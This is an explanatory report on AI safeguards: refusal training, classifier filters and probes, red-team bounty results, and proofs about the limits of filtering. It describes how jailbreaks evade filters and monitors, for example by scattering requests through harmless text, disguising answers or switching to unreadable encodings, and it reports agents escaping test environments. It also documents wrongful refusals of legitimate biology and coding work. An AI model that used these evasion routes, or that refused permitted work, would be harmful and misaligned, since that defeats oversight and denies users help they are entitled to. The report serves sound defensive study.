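# Safeguards on AI models: what input filters, watermarks and data governance can and cannot guarantee

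## What model safeguards are and what a guarantee would mean

Safeguards on AI models are measures developers take to keep a model from causing harm. They can apply to the model itself, its input and output text, the images and articles it produces once they are in circulation, its users, or the company that runs it. Their two broad aims are to prevent misuse, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, and malfunction, such as a model giving false medical advice.

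Developers and vendors sometimes describe safeguards as guarantees, by which they may mean anything from a mathematical proof to a completed checklist. Here, a guarantee means a claim about a safeguard together with the assumptions under which the claim holds.

### How a language model comes to answer, or to refuse

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris" and a little on words such as "a" or "located". The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

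The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and training sets them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect an immense amount of material from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful or private content. In pretraining, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but does not respond consistently. It may answer a question or continue with more questions.

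Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have people rate its outputs, then adjust its weights to favour the outputs that raters prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model learns to refuse requests at this stage. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the training examples can include model replies to irresponsible requests, which teach the model to decline them. A model with this training also turns down some harmless requests.

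Refusal training changes what a model tends to write but may leave the information it learned largely in place. A refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made very probable after certain kinds of request. If a request looks different enough, the probabilities can shift back towards an answer. A jailbreak exploits this by prompting the model in a way that gets it to answer what its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works on most questions in a domain. Developers respond by collecting known attacks and training the model to resist them. As Bengio and colleagues point out, this requires specific examples of failure, so a new kind of attack tends to come before the defence against it.

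### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so users send text and get text back but never get a copy of the weights. The developer can therefore inspect requests, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and fix a fault for all users at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Filters around such a model are software on the user's machine, and Clifford notes that the user can often disable them by changing a few lines of code. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is included in the download, but further training can undo it. Clifford cites a study that put the cost of undoing it in several of Meta's Llama models at under $200. The developer also cannot recall the copies or make users install a corrected version.

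Open weights let researchers examine the model, groups with little money adapt it to their own language or trade, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent tests. If that holds, a safeguard that depends on hosting can restrict any given ability for only a limited time, unless open-model developers find ways to keep the dangerous part of the ability out of the weights.

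The boundary between the two sorts of model is not sharp. Some hosts let customers train a hosted model further. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could also strip its safeguards, just as any downloader could. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but every safeguard that relies on hosting depends on the weights staying secret.

### Where safeguards act

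It helps to sort safeguards by the point at which they act, because the point of action largely settles which harm they can address.

- Training data: developers can remove chosen material before training, which they call data filtering, so that the model never learns, for example, the virology that would help someone make a biological weapon.
- Training: refusal training addresses dangerous requests by teaching the model to decline them, while unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows some hazardous knowledge.
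- Input: an input filter checks what a user sends and can block a request for, say, cyberattack instructions before the model answers.
- Output: an output filter checks what the model has produced and can stop dangerous content that an innocent-looking request has drawn out.
- Marks on content: a watermark (a hidden pattern that a detector with the right key can test for) or signed metadata (a cryptographically signed note in a file about its origin) addresses deception, by helping people to recognise generated material.
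- User accounts: identity checks, monitoring, warnings and bans address the persistent misuser, who would otherwise try again after every block.
- The organisation: data governance, meaning the rules and records by which a company collects, selects, documents, uses and deletes data, addresses carelessness inside the company, such as training on personal records that it had no right to use.

Many of the filters in this list are classifiers, models that assign an item to a category such as harmful or harmless. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) documents known weaknesses in the safeguards at several of these points and describes the Forum's members as using safeguards in layers.

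A safeguard can do its own job perfectly and still not prevent a related harm. A watermark does not stop a model from writing a fraudulent letter, and a filter on a company's servers does not affect someone who runs a different model at home. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, therefore asks developers to begin with a written requirement that names the people the safeguard is meant to stop and the assumptions behind it. The Institute also sorts safeguards into three groups: those that keep such people out of a system, those that stop them once they are in, and those that maintain the other defences. Maintenance is needed because a defence that works at release may fail when a new jailbreak appears.

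### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest kind of guarantee is a theorem under stated assumptions. The standard example is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a calculation, such as a published statistic or a trained model. Whoever runs the calculation adds random noise. The number ε (epsilon) expresses the limit, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The proof covers every attacker, including ones nobody has thought of, which no test can do.

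But a guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST advises judging such a promise by examining a pyramid of conditions, with the privacy parameter ε at the top, security in the middle and the way the organisation collected the data at the bottom. Each level depends on those beneath it, so the mathematical guarantee does not protect against a thief who copies the raw records. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, call common pitfalls in applying the theory "privacy hazards". Proofs about a model's behaviour are even rarer. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet scale these proofs to large models, and that the proofs assume the conditions of use match the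 conditions of testing.

A second kind of guarantee is an error rate on a known population, measured by running the safeguard on a set of items and counting the mistakes. By Clifford's account, OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Such a figure applies to requests like those in the test, but not to people who deliberately look for different ones. Users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. This is compatible with the 82% reduction because those users were not a random sample.

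The relevant evidence on whether a safeguard stops determined opponents comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat it. If they fail, the developer can claim that the safeguard withstood that team for that long. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it measures how much effort they take to find. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time required rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold. The institute says this finding applies only to certain models and categories of request. Several hours of expert work may well deter a casual user, but a well-funded group can pay for it, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person needs no expertise.

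The number of attempts matters as much as the hours. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews developers' published figures on prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and attackers given a hundred tries would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a developer could describe the same model as resisting about 93% of attacks or as failing against about half of attackers given ten tries.

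The fourth kind is a record that a procedure was followed, such as a log, an audit or a published safety policy. At least 12 AI companies had published policies for their most advanced models by late 2025. Such records make a company answerable and allow investigators to reconstruct what went wrong, but they don't establish whether the procedure works. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, of 20 organisations that report under an international AI code. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) describes the companies' commitments as difficult to verify externally, so outsiders can struggle to establish even that a company keeps its own rules.

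One example shows how much these four differ. Suppose a company has a complete log showing that every document in its training data was screened for weapons material. The log can be accurate even if the screen missed half of that material. To learn the miss rate, the company has to run the screen on documents whose contents it already knows. That rate will not hold for documents written to evade the screen, so the company hires a red team, which spends a week trying to get such documents through and fails. This result doesn't show whether an opponent with a month would also fail. Only a theorem could establish that, and nobody can prove one without first defining "weapons material" with mathematical precision.

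### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A detector can flag a harmless or unmarked item, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful or marked one, which is a false negative. Classifiers usually compute a score for each item and flag those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

Neither rate reveals how often a flag is right. That depends also on the base rate, the share of items that really are harmful. Take a detector that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 items, 100 are harmful; the detector flags 90 of these and misses 10. Of the 99,900 harmless items it flags 999. That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are correct, or about 8%. In general, with base rate *r*, detection rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*:

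share of flags that are correct = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Catching more harmful items would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful items, only 9% of its flags would be correct, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%. The choice of test population matters even more. If half the items in a test set are harmful, 99% of the original detector's flags are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a customer who then gets eleven false alarms for every real one.

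How much this matters depends on what the provider does when it flags a request. Withholding one answer from eleven innocent people for each guilty one may be tolerable, but closing their accounts would not be. This is a reason for the graduated approach that Clifford describes, in which a provider responds to repeated blocked requests with a warning, reduced access or a ban. However, repeated blocks are weaker evidence of misuse than they seem, because a virologist with legitimate questions may set off the same filter every working day. Where one successful misuse could be catastrophic, the 10 misses matter more than the 999 false alarms.

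### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, presented the first findings of a separate United Nations panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. They pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

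In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that sophisticated actors can get around them and developers often apply them inconsistently. They call the overall effectiveness of current safeguards uncertain and note significant disagreement among experts over whether they are sufficient. They see a shortage of shared ways to measure how safeguards perform in real use as part of the problem. Without them, a reader cannot easily compare one company's error rate with another's.

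In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep to that judgement. They find that safeguards are improving and attacks have become harder, but that safeguards still do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. They rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they note that some attacks defeat them. They also see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model. Almost all leading models are trained against known attacks. Formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically what a model will do, is little used in deployed systems.

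## How input and output filters work and how well they test

Most input and output filters run alongside the model as separate programs, so a developer can change one without retraining the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since published a successor and the results of attempts to break both, so readers can follow one design from its written policy to its failure counts.

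### From a written policy to a blocked request

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no compute to run, and its behavior is easy to predict. But a list that contains "anthrax" blocks a farmer's question about vaccinating cattle against the disease, and it lets through any dangerous question that doesn't use a listed word. Developers therefore train models called classifiers, which can take the whole text into account.

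Building a classifier starts with a policy on what content to block and what to allow. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution and writes it in ordinary language. The chemical-weapons version forbids content on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the research, gives the shorter example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The policy includes permitted content because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry.

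Sharma and colleagues then generated most of the examples. They used a language model without refusal training to write requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Software expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks and added harmless queries from outside contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate a new set, which is much quicker than collecting examples by hand.

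The researchers then trained Claude models on the labelled examples to act as classifiers. Each classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the text belongs on the forbidden side. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The filters could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Whoever sets these limits decides how many harmless users the company will turn away to catch one more attack.

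In the last step, the software can refuse a flagged request or cut an answer short. With Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, flagged requests go to a less capable model, an arrangement the company calls a fallback. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so the company can set a lower threshold for flagging than if every flag meant a refusal.

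A chatbot's input is mostly what the user types. An AI agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, much of it written by strangers. Instructions planted in this material can steer the agent even when the user's request is harmless, so the input filter has to check everything the agent reads, which can be far more text than a conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in chat, with preset questions, and leave open how well they would work in other settings.

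### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbot users expect to see words appear at once, so Sharma and colleagues' output classifier computes a new score after every token instead of waiting for the complete answer. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. The software stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold.

Once the filter stops an answer, it can't resume it, so the highest score so far determines whether the answer continues, even if later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training by first correcting the classifier's score at each token separately, which keeps learning stable, then gradually shifting to correcting the highest score so far, which matches how the filter is used. A long harmless answer is more likely to be wrongly stopped than a short one, because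 the classifier has more chances to give it a high score by mistake.

The filter also depends on the software around it. During testing, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a fault in the system let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Measuring the error rate of the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

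### The 2025 system and its tests

In the 2025 work, thousands of hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak against one version of the system, and the filter added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals in a different version. These two results often appear together.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that drew out answers to all ten. The testers knew how the system was built. After submitting a report, they learned which of their answers had passed and could try again. To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without refusal training answer the same questions and another model list the details in its answers. A tester's answer passed if it earned at least half as many points against that list as an average answer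 from the model without refusal training.

The testers submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no tester passed on more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that interval.

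Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten questions because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot check the advice at any of them. They illustrate this with a calculation based on their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, they would get detailed answers for all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). Real attackers can retry a failed step or look the answer up elsewhere, so the calculation is a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, not an estimate of risk.

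On a sample of the testers' prompts, refusal training alone let 14% of attacks succeed. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low because many testers had changed the question so much that even a model without safeguards gave a passing answer only 16% of the time.

The prototype was far too strict for general use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The researchers then wrote a longer list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. This improved version covered only chemical weapons. It produced the 0.38-point increase in refusals and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic measured the increase on 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and found it not statistically significant.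 The false-positive rate also depends on the subjects covered, and was about 1.74% when the same improved method had rules for all four kinds of weapon.

The researchers relied on automated tests for the improved version. They generated about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. No single technique in the set got answers to all ten questions. In February 2025, Anthropic then opened a demonstration, also about chemical weapons, to the public. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight of its questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

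Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to attack than a real service. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### Why the successor judges prompt and answer together

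*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier did not flag it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so the output classifier, which saw only the answer, judged it harmless. Both weaknesses came from checking the prompt and the answer separately, since a sentence that is harmless by itself can be dangerous as a reply to a particular prompt.

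Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on postgraduate-level science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this sort and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. The researchers needed no new training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too. But that classifier was larger than the previous output classifier, so the new system took about 50% more compute to run.

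### How a cascade and a probe cut the cost

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking every one carefully wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more, which makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, since its flags lead only to a second check. But it must miss little, because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing.

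The first-stage model checked all traffic but used about a third as much compute as the better second-stage model, which checked only about 10%. If running the better model on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so most further savings would have to come from there.

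A linear probe makes the first stage almost free. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model normally uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations at the current token, *w* for the probe's weights, *b* for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. A probe needs the model's activations, which only the party running the model has, so it suits a developer who hosts the model but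 not an outside firm that sells filters.

Training a probe to work token by token is difficult because the training data labels whole answers. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that tokens the probe already rates as harmless count for very little. They also averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens at a time, so that a spike on one token could not stop an answer.

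Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the low-compute classifier from the two-stage system and almost as well as the high-compute one, although it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the high-compute classifier worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

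In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. A weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) then decides the outcome. Because the first stage uses almost no extra compute, the system's compute use falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 on the same scale, consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

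OpenAI also uses a cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage picks out conversations by topic, such as anything related to biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts at misuse. Filtering by topic is easier, and it leaves the fine distinctions to the classifier that uses more compute.

### What the failure counts establish

To compare these systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, with rewards of up to $25,000 and later $35,000. There were now eight forbidden questions, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk failure whenever a single attack drew out answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They divided the number of failures by the number of queries because some systems had been tested much more than others. The table shows 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

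| System | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Failures per thousand queries (95% interval) | Cost of filter (older system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
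| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports in its summary that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. The point estimates are consistent with this, but they are based on only 13 failures for the older system and 2 for the exchange classifier. If failures occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson model), the older system's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The exchange classifier's could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.032, a range that covers nearly all of the older system's.

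Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in this comparison. If it were as weak as the older system, it would have had three or four of the 15 failures on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system against the older one gives about 15%. Chance could easily produce either result, so both are weak evidence of an improvement.

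The case is stronger when the three newer systems, which all judge the prompt and answer together, are pooled. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 4% and 5% of the time. The data therefore give some support to judging whole exchanges, but they don't show how the three systems rank.

These figures understate the uncertainty. The Poisson model treats queries as independent, but one person may send thousands while refining a single idea. The rate also depends on how well people use their queries, since a team that wastes half its attempts halves the measured rate. Cunningham and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding participants who rarely triggered the classifiers and so may not have been attacking.

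The tests also differed in ways other than filter design. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the older system did. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist attacks better, so some of the gain may come from size. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, and raised the reward for universal jailbreaks. Better-equipped testers should find more failures, so these changes probably made the later systems look worse than they would have under the earlier rules.

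Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. From that baseline, the reduction is about a third, and the two-stage system refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also counts every refused query, whether or not the refusal was correct, so it doesn't measure how many harmless users the system turned away. The figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a trial that records what a filter would do without affecting users.

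### What it means that nobody found a universal jailbreak

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found its one high-risk failure after 30 hours, and nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.015 per thousand for 198,000 queries.

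This limit is too high to show an improvement over the older system, in which testers had found four universal jailbreaks, or about 0.006 per thousand queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. The result does show that a universal jailbreak was hard for these testers to find with these rewards and in this amount of time, which is useful for assessing attackers of similar skill and patience.

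The two-stage system withstood one group of attackers but not another. Paid testers sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to security because a person whose prompt is blocked will try something else. The improved 2025 classifiers stopped over 95% of the automated prompts, and no technique in that set worked on every question. Within a week of the public demonstration, somebody had a technique that worked on every question. A developer who keeps adjusting a filter against the same prompts will also fit it to them, which is why Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming. A fixed set is still good for quick comparisons, such as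 checking whether an update has broken something. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute reported from a case study of monitors that the choice of attack policy can also make an evaluation misleading.

### Results from 2026

Outside testers with more expertise have had more success than the bounty hunters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) explains the roughly 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. The experts jailbroke one leading model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Another, released six months later, took them over 7 hours and required a new technique. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, which is among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work (Davies, 2025), gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems answered certain malicious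 requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models do not seem to be better protected. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The effort a company puts into its defences appears to matter much more. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the number of expert hours a jailbreak takes becomes a less reliable measure of safety.

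Tests in cybersecurity have produced similar results. The Decoder's May 2026 news report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

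OpenAI has since strengthened several layers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company added classifiers that use the model's activations with the release of GPT-5.6. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it used new training techniques to make refusals more robust and improved how the safeguards handle context that spans several conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. Achieving both requires a model or classifier that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because moving a threshold can improve only one of them.

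Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had got past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, and the company expects people to find others. It considers full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model, a judgement based on experience rather than on the theorems about filtering.

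The post also says that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material that poses little danger. A raw count of jailbreaks would give such a case the same weight as a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

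### Who bears the cost of wrongful refusals

A filter with a safety margin refuses some requests that are very likely harmless, and these refusals affect some users more than others. Suppose that 1 query in 100 concerns chemistry or biology and that all of a filter's refusals fall on those queries. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that people asking about these subjects had 5% of those queries refused. Sharma and colleagues found a less extreme effect in the same direction. Their improved classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

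Biologists have faced the most extreme filtering. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon and it did not yet have a more precise filter. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the update that followed in August. The company rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now rarely encounter one.

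About 15 of every 100 fallbacks remain after the update, and they heavily affect professionals. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In these subjects, the same knowledge can be used for legitimate work or to cause harm. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Even a more accurate classifier cannot tell an honest request from a dishonest one if their wording is the same. To address this, Anthropic plans to give verified researchers separate access and will assess the person instead of the text.

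The 85% also covers only false alarms. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from a narrower safety margin. False alarms increased for programmers when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, because the new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

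Errors can also vary with language. AISI warns that an attacker and a capable model may converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand, which would cause the monitor to miss harmful content. A classifier with a poor grasp of a language could also misread harmless requests and refuse them. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data, which should help but doesn't show how well the filter works in each language. Cunningham and colleagues give a single refusal rate for all traffic, and the rate could be much higher in a language that few Claude users speak without noticeably changing the overall figure.

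Users can object to a wrongful refusal only if they know about it. Fable 5 at first had some safeguards, outside cybersecurity and biology, that acted without the user's knowledge. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Anthropic's apology for them. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand probing by attackers, while it could release hidden ones quickly and target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible, with a reason given to developers who use the model through their own software.

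## What has been proved about the limits of filtering

Red-team counts and refusal rates describe particular filters, so they don't rule out a better one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models respond to harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can detect. Other researchers have derived limits from statistics and from the theory of what computers can decide. All these results depend on assumptions that hold for only some real filters.

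### The premises of the 2025 theorem

Ball and colleagues consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to a model. They treat the model as untrusted, like a product from a supplier whose work the buyer cannot inspect.

Ball and colleagues' central assumption is that the filter has much less computing power than the model. If the model can spend about *T* steps on each token, their theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *T*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. They prove that such a number exists but do not calculate it. If ε were ½ and the model could take a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a thousand steps. It would not cover a filter with half the model's computing power. They defend the assumption by arguing that anyone with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place,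 and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability. Otherwise, it could block every harmful prompt simply by rejecting everything. There must also be too many innocent prompts for anyone to list.

The filter also has no access to the model's internals. Whoever trains the filter may send the model prompts and study its replies, but once in use, the filter works from the prompt alone.

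The remaining premise comes from cryptography: time-lock puzzles exist.

### Time-lock puzzles and the idea of the proof

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Making the puzzle is much faster than solving it, and extra computers don't speed up the solving because each step needs the result of the one before.

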